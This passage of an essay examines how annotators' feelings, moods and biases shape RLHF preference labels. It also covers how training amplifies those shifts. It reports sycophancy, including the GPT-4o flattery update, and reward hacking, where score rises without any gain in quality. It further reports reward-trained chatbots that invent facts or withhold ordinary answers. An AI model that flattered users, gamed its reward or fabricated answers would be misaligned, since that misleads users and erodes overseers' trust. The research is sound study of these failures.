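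Greene was answering the philosopher Peter Railton, who trusts moral intuitions more than he does and thinks that people who condemn Julie and Mark may be responding to a real risk to the siblings' relationship. Greene thinks they disagree mostly about emphasis.

The advice about unfamiliar problems is hard to follow, however, because it's unclear which problems count as unfamiliar, and *Neurons and normativity* (Dale, 2020) criticises Greene on this point. Most situations have both old and new features. A chatbot's conversation with a suicidal teenager is a new kind of event, but people have long experience of what despair sounds like and which answers make it worse. An annotator who feels alarmed may be responding to the familiar features.

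Greene also claims that reasoning about consequences is more trustworthy in such cases. That claim depends on his dual-process theory, which many cognitive scientists have rejected on empirical grounds, as Dale and Gawronski note in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*. His finding about personal force doesn't depend on the theory, so it still supports the argument that people's answers are inconsistent even if the theory is wrong.

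### What feelings might reveal

Someone could accept all of this and still believe that morality begins with feeling, a view called sentimentalism. David Hume wrote in 1740 that a person who examines a deliberate murder will find motives, actions and intentions, but won't find its wickedness until they look inward and notice their own disapproval. One objection is that feelings change with mood and distance, while the wrongness of a murder does not. Hume replied that people correct for this. A loyal servant may inspire more affection than a hero in a history book, but people don't conclude that the servant is the better man. However, this correction seems to need a standard that isn't just another feeling.

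Jesse Prinz defended a bolder version in *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007). He argued that to think an act wrong is to be disposed to feel disapproval of it, and that if a person has that disposition, the act is wrong for them. On his view, an annotator's passing irritation may misrepresent their values, but their settled anger can hardly be mistaken. This makes it too hard to be wrong about morality. A society that steadily despises a harmless minority would not be mistaken by its own standards, a consequence that Prinz, a relativist, largely accepts.

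In *Sentimental Rules* (2004), Shaun Nichols argues that moral judgment involves both a set of rules and the feelings that give some of them special force. He found that people treat a disgusting breach of etiquette, such as spitting into one's water glass at dinner, more like a moral offence than an ordinary breach. They consider it more serious, and wrong even if the host allows it. Nichols also suggested that rules are more likely to last for generations if they forbid things people already find upsetting. But a rule's survival doesn't show that it is good. A ban on sharing food with a lower caste could last for centuries in the same way.

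Other philosophers think that emotions reveal values without creating them. In *Emotions, Values, and Agency* (2016), Christine Tappolet argued that emotions resemble perceptions. Fear presents a dog as dangerous much as sight presents it as brown, and people may trust the fear unless they have reason to doubt it. But it makes sense to ask why someone fears a dog, and a good answer will mention its teeth or growling, whereas nobody needs a reason to see that it is brown. The teeth and growling seem to be the real evidence of danger, so the fear adds little.

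Michael Brady presses this objection in *Emotional Insight* (2013) and gives emotions a more modest function. An emotion keeps a person's attention on its object and prompts them to look for reasons. An annotator who feels uneasy about a reply may reread it and notice that it implies the user is to blame for being ill. This is plausible, but an angry reader also tends to look for things that justify the anger, so what they find may not be independent support. If Brady is right, a feeling followed by a careful second look is better evidence than the feeling alone, but a preference label doesn't show whether the annotator looked again.

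### How much a feeling should count

A feeling is evidence that an act is wrong to the degree that people are likelier to have it when the act is wrong than when it is not. If people are equally likely to have the feeling in both cases, it is no evidence at all, however strong it is. The amount of evidence follows from Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability:

P(harmful | alarm) = P(alarm | harmful) × P(harmful) / P(alarm)

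Suppose an annotator reads 1,000 chatbot outputs, of which 200 are harmful, and feels alarm at 80% of the harmful ones, or 160. If 10% of the 800 harmless outputs also cause alarm, there are 80 false alarms, so 160 of the 240 alarming outputs, or 67%, are harmful. If 60% of the harmless outputs cause alarm, there are 480 false alarms, and only 160 of the 640 alarming outputs are harmful. That is 25%, slightly above the 20% the developer would have assumed without the annotator.

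| Harmless outputs that cause alarm | Chance an alarming output is harmful | Chance a calming or neutral output is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 5% |
| 60% | 25% | 11% |
| 80% | 20% | 20% |

Both annotators catch the same 160 harmful outputs and differ only in their false alarms. The more easily alarmed annotator is still somewhat useful, mainly when they stay calm, because the outputs that don't alarm them have an 11% chance of being harmful, compared with 20% for all outputs.

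The same annotator can also be reliable on one set of outputs and unreliable on another. If only 2% of outputs were harmful, as might happen with everyday questions, the annotator with the 10% false alarm rate would raise 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones per 1,000 outputs, so an alarming output would be harmful only 14% of the time. A second annotator helps if the two make mistakes independently. With 20% of outputs harmful and a 10% false alarm rate for each annotator, an output that alarms both has a 94% chance of being harmful. If the same harmless outputs alarm them both, because they share a background or a phobia, the second alarm adds much less evidence, and possibly none.

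Debunking arguments are largely claims about false alarms. If personal force horrifies people whether or not the act is wrong, their horror is weak evidence of wrongness in cases where personal force is the main difference. Those who think disgust has no moral authority believe its false alarm rate is high. A false alarm rate measured on familiar cases may not hold for new ones, which is the sensible part of Greene's warning.

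To measure these rates, a developer needs a way to identify harmful outputs without relying on the annotator's feeling. A pharmacist can check whether a reply gave a dangerous dose, but any list of cruel replies will depend on somebody's moral judgment, so Berker's objection applies here again.

### What annotators' judgments are for

Whose judgment should count depends on why the developer asked annotators. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators can extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about some fact, or have authority to decide how the system should behave.

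In a hypothetical case, a tenant who has fallen behind on rent after an illness asks a chatbot for help. The reply explains how to negotiate with the landlord but adds that the tenant should have saved more. Thirty of 100 annotators are angry at this remark and mark the reply as harmful.

If the annotators are extending the designers' judgments, their anger matters only as evidence of what the designers would think. Designers who don't mind the remark can overrule all 30 annotators, and Coyne says they would have no reason not to. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained with human feedback, mostly fits this case. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they were inclined to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

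If the annotators are providing evidence about whether the remark does harm, their anger counts to the extent that it passes the test above. At the rates in the first row of the table, a harmful reply should alarm about 80 annotators and a harmless one about 10. The actual number, 30, is far from both, which suggests that the annotators are not interchangeable. Perhaps the 30 have been poor or ill themselves and recognise a harm that the others miss, or perhaps they just dislike lectures. Coyne recommends a wide range of annotators for such questions, because sometimes only people in a certain position can foresee how something will hurt them.

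Annotators can also provide evidence about what a community finds offensive. If a reply angers 30 of 100 annotators, that 30% is the result the developer wants, and it would be a mistake to label the reply "not offensive" because most people didn't mind. Annotators need no expertise for this, and their anger doesn't have to be right about harm, because the developer is asking what offends people. Their anger can still mislead if it came from something unrelated to the reply, or if these 100 people are not typical of the community.

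Under the authority model, the anger counts because of who the annotators are. They act as what Coyne calls a "mini-legislature", and the designers must respect the result even if they think it mistaken. A vote counts even if the voter was angry, so filtering these judgments for emotion would defeat the purpose. The 30 may still lose to the 70, although Coyne notes that majority rule is open to dispute, particularly if the same minority always loses. He also requires that the annotators be a random or representative sample of the public and that the designers have agreed to be bound by them. Few datasets are that representative, so most paid annotators today have no such authority.

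Annotators rarely know which role they have. OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but didn't say by whose standard. An annotator who is angry about the remark to the tenant can't tell whether to report the anger, set it aside or guess how the company would feel. Coyne thinks such confusion may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. He also warns that a company that claims its annotators speak for the public, while removing those who disagree with its designers, seems less responsible for the result than it is.

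Coyne proposes splitting the task up. Factual accuracy should be judged on evidence from people who know the subject, and offensiveness on evidence about community standards. The designers can decide matters of style, since it is their product, and a representative group should decide whether a chatbot takes sides in political controversies. This is sensible, but the remark to the tenant involves style, harm and offence all at once, so somebody would still have to decide how much each counts. Coyne admits that this raises the same question about whose judgment should prevail.

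### Whether preferences are the right target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong thing to aim for, which would be a problem for all of these roles. A ranking of two replies leaves out what people value about them, such as kindness or honesty. Some values may also have no common scale, so a person might have no settled view of how much honesty to give up for a kinder reply, but a reward model still has to give each reply a single number. And the standard theory of rational choice covers how to pursue preferences consistently but not which preferences are acceptable, so it doesn't rule out a taste for seeing others humiliated.

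Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers align an AI system with standards that suit its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people it affects negotiate those standards. Human professions already work somewhat like this. A patient may be furious with a doctor who refuses to prescribe antibiotics for a cold, even though the doctor has done the job properly, but if the patient is furious because the doctor mocked them, the doctor has done it badly. The anger may be equally strong in both cases, and either way it is a reason to compare what the doctor did with what doctors owe their patients.

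For annotators, this would make an angry reaction a reason to check the reply against the standard, whereas in current training it would count against the reply. Feelings would still play a part. A standard for assistants would probably include words like "respectful", and people would have to judge whether it is respectful to tell a sick tenant that they should have saved more. People would also bring their feelings to the negotiations, where anger at how a chatbot treated them might be a good reason to change the standard.

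## How annotators' feelings enter preference labels

Developers almost never know whether an annotator was angry, so they can't decide how much that anger should count. A preference dataset usually contains the prompt, the two replies and the choice, sometimes with a time and an annotator's ID. Researchers who study annotators more closely have mostly recorded where annotators look, what they believe or how often they change their answers, and very few have recorded what annotators feel while they label.

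Most of the evidence about annotators' feelings is indirect. Annotators may be tired or upset before they read anything, they may be easily offended in general, or they may react to the reply itself. The evidence is strongest for reactions to the reply and weakest for being tired or upset beforehand. People often prefer replies that are warm and agree with them, especially when the conversation is about themselves.

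### Watching annotators work

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked how people read in 1,000 preference comparisons, with three annotators for each. Annotators who reread the replies tended to agree with one another more, while those who read for longer tended to agree less, probably because they were unsure. Annotators also often skipped the last part of a reply. If this habit is common, a reply that opens with sympathy and ends with practical advice could win on its sympathy alone, although the study did not test this.

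*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) describes a system that records gaze and mouse position about ten times a second while people question chatbots and judge the answers. These records show what held someone's attention, but a long look could come from disgust, delight or confusion.

Some research on labelling includes mood and fatigue, but simulates them. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) proposes a system that considers both when choosing who should label an item, and tests it on simulated moods. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) cites 2023 research in which people's judgments of abusive language shifted between sessions. It simulates an annotator who tires, because its tweet dataset doesn't record how anyone's accuracy changed over time.

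### The strained annotator

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk distinguish moods that average out from moods that many annotators share. They also guess that annotators under sustained psychological strain come to favour replies that acknowledge emotion immediately, validate the user unconditionally, and mirror and dwell on the user's feelings before turning to advice. For the user who is panicking about a presentation, a strained annotator would prefer a reply that dwells on how frightening it must feel over one that moves quickly to practising the slides.

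The argument combines affect-as-information, the theory behind the disgust experiments, with attachment theory, which studies how people seek comfort from others. Distress makes people want closeness and safety, so a distressed annotator may respond more strongly to a reply that offers both, even though it is addressed to somebody else.

The strain could come from an earlier job, if the same workers move between screening violent material and comparing chatbot replies. It could also come from the comparisons themselves, since some prompts describe abuse or self-harm. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions:

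1. The more distressing content annotators have seen, the more they prefer unconditionally validating replies.
2. In the finished models, the validating style is strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on neutral questions.
3. Models whose annotators worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts and least on neutral ones.
4. When users are distressed, affected models do more validating, relative to steering them towards help or solutions, than models trained under standard conditions.
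5. When a message could call for either a safety refusal or support, such as one that mentions suicidal thoughts, affected models lean towards support over a formulaic refusal.

Only the first prediction is about annotators, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. The other four are about models and could come true for other reasons. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk contrast their hypothesis with training that makes a chatbot warmer on every topic, but a company might deliberately make its chatbot comforting only when users are upset, which would also fit the second prediction. They acknowledge deliberate design as a rival explanation. Their planned pilot study will test whether they can measure the validating style reliably, but it can't show what caused the style. It uses versions of Tulu 3, an open model for which the AI model GPT-4o supplied preference ratings.

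Most of the evidence that strain is common comes from content moderation and safety labelling. Workers in those jobs have described repeated exposure to violent and abusive material, high daily volumes, insecure contracts and little mental health support. There is much less public evidence about people who compare chatbot replies, and none of it shows that strain changed their preference labels.

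Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. An exhausted annotator might become detached and find a long, sympathetic reply tiresome, which would push the labels the other way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say their hypothesis would be weaker if labels stayed stable over time after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions. A company with timestamps and annotator IDs could check this without asking annotators how they felt.

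### The same question on another day

If passing states affect judgments, people should sometimes answer the same question differently on different days. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested how often this happens with a serious moral choice in *Moral Change or Noise?* They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight facts, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and how much the patient used to drink. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of them came up twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the order of the facts and the position of the patients to make the repeats hard to recognise.

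The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. On average, they changed their answers to the repeated comparisons 6% to 20% of the time. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured one patient, and less consistent when the facts were evenly split.

Keswani and colleagues did not measure emotion, so they can't say whether mood caused any of the changes. People can also change their answers without any change in mood or values, because someone who rates two patients nearly equally may choose either one. In the Bradley-Terry model, a person whose scores for two patients differ by 2.75 will choose the lower-scored one about 6% of the time, and this rises to about 20% when the scores differ by 1.4. Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes are more than random noise, partly because they were more common in difficult comparisons,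 but a person with constant values and some randomness in their choices would show that pattern too.

Some of the other patterns do suggest that people changed how they made decisions. Many of the more consistent participants relied on fewer facts in later sessions. They may have been taking a shortcut because they were tired, or they may have worked out what mattered most to them. A developer would want to ignore changes caused by tiredness and learn from changes that reflect what people care about, but the choices look the same. The problem was worst for participants who were unstable both in their answers and in how they weighed the facts. Models trained on their individual choices had error rates about 16 percentage points higher than models trained on the choices of the most stable participants.

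The sample probably understates how inconsistent people are, because it includes only the 404 of the original 1,410 participants who kept returning and passed the attention checks. Paid annotators on a long shift may be less careful.

A much smaller study comes closer to recording a feeling, because one of its labels was "annoying". In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled examples of a rhetorical habit in research papers, and 80 examples were repeated without warning. One annotator gave the same label 61 times and the other 67 times. The second annotator called 5.6% of the 2026 examples annoying in one batch and 10.0% in a later batch on a different day, while the rate stayed flat within each batch. That looks like a difference in mood between days, but the team had analysed the first batch before labelling the second, which could also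 have changed what the annotator noticed. With only two annotators, the study can only illustrate how a passing mood might appear in labels.

### Values, beliefs and identity

Lasting differences between annotators are easier to study, because a single questionnaire can measure them. The best-known work is about offensive language. In 2022 Maarten Sap and colleagues reported that annotators who were more conservative, or who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. They were also more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. The D3CODE dataset extended this work to more than 4,000 people in 21 countries, who rated how offensive sentences were and answered questions about their moral values. Ratings differed between regions, and moral values helped to explain the differences.

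Beliefs can also affect judgments that are supposed to be factual. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) found that online workers' errors in rating the truthfulness of statements varied with their political affiliation and their opinions on particular issues. More confident workers made larger errors, and the most biased groups tended to finish faster.

Annotators don't always label according to their own values. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) reports interviews with workers about how they labelled misogynistic tweets. They worried about their approval ratings and about losing pay if the client rejected their work, so they put the instructions and what they thought the client wanted ahead of their own values. An annotator may therefore find a reply hurtful and still mark it as acceptable. The label then reflects the annotator's reaction less than a developer might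 assume, because it is partly a guess about what the developer wants.

Researchers have also found lasting differences between annotators in the preference labels themselves. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven datasets without deciding in advance what to look for. They represented each reply as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and trained a small neural network to break the difference between two replies into a few recurring features. An AI model described each feature in words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred, after allowing for the reply's length.

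One of the datasets, Community Alignment, identifies its annotators, so Movva and colleagues could measure how much the annotators' tastes differed. The annotators differed most over whether a reply used paragraphs or bullet points. Most preferred bullet points, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. The second most divisive feature was also about format. Some preferences varied with country, gender or politics, but no difference in values divided individual annotators as much as format did, even though they had been told to have conversations about values.

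None of this shows that emotion causes the differences. Two people may disagree about whether a joke is offensive because only one of them feels hurt, or because they feel the same but disagree about what counts as offensive. The studies recorded beliefs, identity, personality and choices, which aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. Disgust sensitivity, which predicts harsher moral judgments in general, would therefore be useful to measure in annotators.

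### Warm replies

In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), people chose between pairs of conversations that AI judges had scored for empathy. When the scores differed by one point, people chose the more empathic conversation 51% of the time, no better than chance. They chose it 73% of the time when the scores differed by five points and 93% when they differed by ten, which correspond to reward gaps of about 1.0 and 2.6 in the Bradley-Terry model. A clear difference in empathy can therefore decide most of the labels on a pair, at least when the two conversations differ mainly in empathy.

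Warmth can also affect how people rate a chatbot's other qualities. Participants in *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (2025) used a chatbot that either did or did not respond to their emotions. Those with the emotion-sensitive version rated it as more supportive, but also as more capable, knowledgeable and trustworthy. If annotators do the same, warmth will affect their labels even when they are asked to judge only expertise. The ratings may be partly right, though, since noticing that a user is upset is a useful ability.

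How warm a reply feels also depends on things outside the reply. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people said whether they wanted to talk to a human or an AI, but did not always get their choice. Those who talked to an AI rated its empathy higher if they had chosen one, though an AI judge found no significant difference in empathy between the replies the two groups received. A reaction that seemed integral to the reply was therefore partly incidental, because it depended on what the person had wanted before the conversation began. Annotators' general like or dislike of chatbots could affect their labels in the same way.

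### Agreement and flattery

Most of the evidence on flattery comes from people discussing their own lives or opinions. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a sycophantic chatbot made people surer that they were right and raised their ratings of quality by about 9%.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) examined choices, which resemble preference labels more closely than ratings do. Five hundred people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic AI received 54.6% of the votes, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

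However, flattery seems to have a limit. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of the same model. One version had instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement, another to be mildly sycophantic, and a third to be strongly sycophantic, while the fourth had no special instructions. On five-point scales, people gave the accuracy-focused version 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. They also rated the accuracy-focused version as less respectful, although it had instructions to be respectful.

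The two sycophantic versions scored no better than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one was already agreeable. In separate tests, the ordinary version sided with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers, where 50% would be neutral. So people may penalise disagreement without rewarding extra flattery. This doesn't fit well with the 54.6% who chose the sycophantic AI, but those people had tried all three versions, and differences that hardly affect separate ratings can decide a direct comparison.

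Naveed and Fain did not vary agreement and warmth separately, so people may have disliked being contradicted, or only the way the AI did it. People also did not knowingly choose wrong answers, because the topics they discussed were matters of opinion. The accuracy-focused version was much better at sticking to correct answers under pressure, with 82% right at the end compared with 60% for the ordinary version, but this was in a separate test of factual questions.

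Paid annotators usually read conversations between a chatbot and somebody else. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, asked 94 Americans to judge replies to strangers' Reddit posts. A model had written each reply as itself, as a close friend or as a therapist. The friend and therapist replies were both more soothing than those the model wrote as itself. The friend replies agreed more with the poster's version of events, while the therapist replies more often suggested another way to see what had happened. The readers rated the friend and therapist replies as about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4.

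This is some evidence that agreement is less appealing when it is directed at someone else. The friend's replies were only modestly more agreeable than the therapist's, though, so the study could have missed a small preference. The readers also often missed agreement. A majority of them noticed it in only 18 of the 30 instances where two clinically trained raters had both found it. Annotators who don't notice that a reply endorses a one-sided story can't mark it down for that, even if they are instructed to.

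Preference labels also provide some direct evidence. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite a 2023 analysis of existing preference data by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found that replies matching a user's views were more likely to be preferred.

### Thumbs up for GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

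In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account in May, it said that the GPT‑4o update had added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can click after a reply. OpenAI said that such feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies. It believed that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

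Users' reactions then influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI gave it to a small number of users before the launch, and they seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not specifically flag sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it. The company relied on the users' approval and released the update, a decision it later said was "the wrong call".

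The testers and the users were both reporting how the model made them feel. The testers couldn't fully explain their unease, but it was a better guide to the problem than the users' approval or OpenAI's tests, probably because the testers knew how the model was supposed to behave and had compared many versions. A rule that discounted every judgment based on feeling would have excluded OpenAI's best warning of the problem.

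The case doesn't show how much the thumbs data contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish the feedback, so nobody outside the company can check how often people clicked thumbs-up because they felt flattered.

### Jokes, optimism and refusals

Preferences about emotional tone differed across the datasets that Movva and colleagues analysed. Flippant jokes made a reply more likely to be preferred in data from Reddit and from LMArena, a public website where users compare answers from different models, but less likely in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and in PRISM, a dataset of conversations on contentious subjects. Reddit users favoured anecdotes and encouragement over practical guidance, while annotators for Community Alignment favoured practical steps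 over advice about mindset. They also liked optimistic replies that left out criticism, whereas criticism helped a reply on Reddit.

It is risky to infer annotators' feelings from correlations in preference data. In Community Alignment, replies that mentioned environmental sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. The annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant answers, because when the researchers read the examples, they found that the prompts mostly had nothing to do with sustainability. Hostility to environmentalism seems less likely, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centre or left.

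On LMArena, refusing a request lowered a reply's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, one of the largest effects in that dataset. In the clearest examples, one model correctly refused a toxic request, the other often produced unsafe content, and users overwhelmingly voted for the unsafe answer. Among HH-RLHF annotators, by contrast, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered a reply's chance of winning by 14 points.

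LMArena users write their own prompts, so a refusal denies them something they asked for. They may vote against it because it feels like a lecture, or because they wanted the answer. Neither reason has much to do with whether answering would have been safe.

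## What training does with an emotional shift in the labels

A small emotional shift in preference labels can become a large shift in the chatbot's behaviour, because training favours whatever annotators prefer, even if they prefer it only slightly. Researchers can't tell from the labels whether the shift is a mistake, since someone who values gentleness may make the same choices as someone who merely flinches at bluntness.

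### From the labels to the chatbot

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who suspect that strained annotators favour comforting replies, worked out how such a shift would pass through each stage of training. Let p0 be the probability that an annotator in an ordinary state prefers the warm reply to the blunt one. Strain adds d to that probability, and a fraction f of the labels come from strained annotators. The average preference is then

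(1 − f) × p0 + f × (p0 + d) = p0 + f × d

In their example, f is 0.20 and d is 0.15. If p0 is 0.50, out of 1,000 labels, the 800 from ordinary annotators include 400 votes for the warm reply, and the 200 from strained annotators include 130. The warm reply gets 530 votes in total, so its share is 0.53 instead of 0.50.

The reward model infers a score gap from these votes by using the Bradley-Terry formula in reverse:

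score gap = ln(p / (1 − p))

The gap is 0 when p is 0.50 and about 0.12 when p is 0.53.

In the last stage, a penalty of strength L discourages the chatbot from moving away from the starting model. If training finds the best possible balance between score and penalty, the odds of the chatbot giving one answer rather than another are

odds after training = odds before training × exp(score gap / L)

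The extra 0.12 therefore multiplies the odds of the warm reply by exp(0.12 / L), which is only 1.13 when L is 1 but about 3.3 when L is 0.1. With L at 0.1, a chatbot that would otherwise have given the two replies equally often gives the warm one about 77% of the time, so a shift of three percentage points in the labels produces a shift of 27 points in the answers.

These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured f or d for annotators. The formula also describes an ideal that real training doesn't reach. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) used a range of values for L that includes 0.01, though on a different scale of scores. With L at 0.01, the formula would multiply the odds by about 160,000. It is a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size, and later stages of training may weaken the effect.

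The usual test of a reward model wouldn't reveal the problem. Developers set some labels aside and check whether the reward model predicts them. If the same strained annotators supplied those labels, a reward model that has learned their shift will score better than one that hasn't.

### Shared moods and more labels

Moods that vary independently around zero average out, but the strain in this example doesn't, because no annotators are pushed equally far the other way. So the warm reply's share settles around 53% however many labels the developers collect. With 1,000 labels, the random error in that share is typically about 1.6 percentage points, by the standard formula for independently chosen annotators given in *Judging with Confidence* (2025).

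Annotators at one company may also share schedules, managers and upsetting material, which can make their moods similar. This correlation doesn't change the average shift, which is still f × d, but it reduces how much the labels can tell a developer. For N annotators in equal groups of n, with a correlation of c between members of the same group,

effective number of annotators = N / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

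With 1,000 annotators in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 1,000 / 20.9, or about 48. Random error rises from 1.6 points to about 7, so a developer could no longer distinguish 53% from 50%. Correlation makes the shift harder to detect but doesn't cause it.

Moods that average zero also cancel out more slowly when they are correlated, as when a whole team has a bad month. A variance formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) implies that a group of any size with a correlation of 0.1 provides no more information than ten independent annotators, so five such groups provide no more than 50. Splitting the same 1,000 people into 50 groups of 20 would raise the effective number to about 345, provided the groups worked under different conditions. The correlation of 0.1 is another guess, because nobody has measured it among annotators who compare chatbot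 replies.

### When training amplifies agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved a condition for when optimizing a reward makes a trait more common. They mainly study agreement with a user's false belief, but their first theorem covers any trait that can be given a number, including warmth. Training makes the trait more common exactly when, across the answers the starting model might write, the trait is positively correlated with exp(score / L). When training is very light, the condition is that answers with the trait score higher on average than answers without it.

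The effect also depends on how often the starting model agrees with false beliefs. If agreeing answers all score 0.12 more than correcting ones and L is 0.1, training would raise that rate from 30% to about 59%, but from 1% to only about 3%.

Shapira and colleagues then traced the score gap back to the labels. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create it. Each such pair has log-odds ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that annotators prefer the agreeing answer. If the reward model can fit annotators' preferences exactly, agreeing answers get the higher average score if and only if the average of these log-odds is above zero.

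Very light training can make agreement rarer even when annotators prefer it most of the time. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are mildly flattering, and 60% of annotators prefer them to a correction. The remaining tenth endorse the user's plan to stop taking a vital medicine, and only 1% of annotators prefer them. Annotators choose agreement 54% of the time overall. But the log-odds of choosing agreement are 0.41 for each mild answer and −4.6 for each dangerous one. The average is about −0.09, so very light training would make agreement slightly rarer.

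Stronger training reverses this. With L at 1, a model that agreed half the time would end up agreeing about 57% of the time, because training nearly eliminates the dangerous answer, which alarms annotators, while favouring the mildly flattering ones.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or doubts a right one. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers rose, agreement became more common on questions where the reward favoured it and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

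The theorems assume unlimited labels and perfect optimization, which no developer has. They also don't explain why annotators would prefer agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest that annotators may choose the answer that feels more supportive, even when they don't share the user's belief, or may have the same misconception as the user. They conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies. If they are right, thumbs-up data from users would be riskier than labels from paid annotators who read strangers' conversations.

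### When the score rises and quality doesn't

A reward model only approximates what people want, so a high score can come from its mistakes. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gao and colleagues trained a model against one reward model and measured its quality with a stronger one. The score from the first reward model kept rising, while the score from the stronger one peaked and then fell. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in methods that don't train a separate reward model. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before. New feedback would help even less with an emotional shift if the annotators were still under the same strain.

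Wang and colleagues found a milder version. Quality levelled off instead of falling, but by the end of training, 41% to 66% of the increase in score had no matching gain in quality. They attribute the levelling off to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In an exploratory run with a weaker penalty, quality fell slightly from its peak.

Their experiment also shows that training on the same labels can produce different habits. They trained reward models from different model families on the same preference data. One gave higher scores to confident detail, and chatbots trained with it invented facts in response to at least 97% of questions about laws, towns and other things that don't exist. Another gave higher scores to signs of diligence, and chatbots trained with it left most ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. A preference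 for comfort in the labels could likewise produce patience in one chatbot and stock phrases of sympathy in another.

Agreement with users' mistakes, however, did not increase. The reward models scored agreeing answers about the same as other answers, although the agreeing answers were clearly worse. This fits the theory of Shapira and colleagues, because an error can persist if the reward model doesn't penalize it, but training makes it more common only if it earns a higher score. The chatbots were small and the labels came from other reward models, so the study can't show how large such effects are with human annotators.

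*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined length, structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, and found that training data was skewed towards these features and that preference models often scored them differently than people did. Some of a chatbot's distortion may therefore come from how the reward model learned from the labels rather than from the annotators' feelings.

### The same choices from different values

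The calculation that turned 0.50 into 0.53 started from an assumption about what annotators would choose without strain. A developer sees only the 0.53. It could be 0.50 plus three points from strain, or a real preference of 0.53. If strain makes annotators impatient with sympathy, it could also be 0.56 minus three points.

Individual annotators pose the same problem. An annotator who always rejects blunt answers may believe that people deserve gentleness, in which case the labels express their values. But the same labels could come from an annotator who wants users to get the most useful answer and flinches at a blunt tone before weighing the advice.

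If the annotator rejects blunt answers nine times in ten, the Bradley-Terry gap between gentle and blunt answers is about 2.2. That gap is the sum of how much they value gentleness and how much the flinch affects them. It could be 2.2 + 0, 0 + 2.2, or even −1 + 3.2 for someone who would prefer blunt answers if they didn't flinch. With more labels, we could estimate the total more precisely, but we still wouldn't know how to divide it.

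Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by their values and a "planner", the process that turns those values into choices, including any biases. For any behaviour and any set of values, some planner would produce that behaviour from those values. This holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

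Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help here. Three very simple explanations fit the annotator who always rejects blunt answers:

- They have no values and reject blunt answers automatically.
- Their only value is rejecting blunt answers, and they pursue it perfectly.
- Their only value is accepting blunt answers, and they always do the opposite of what they value.

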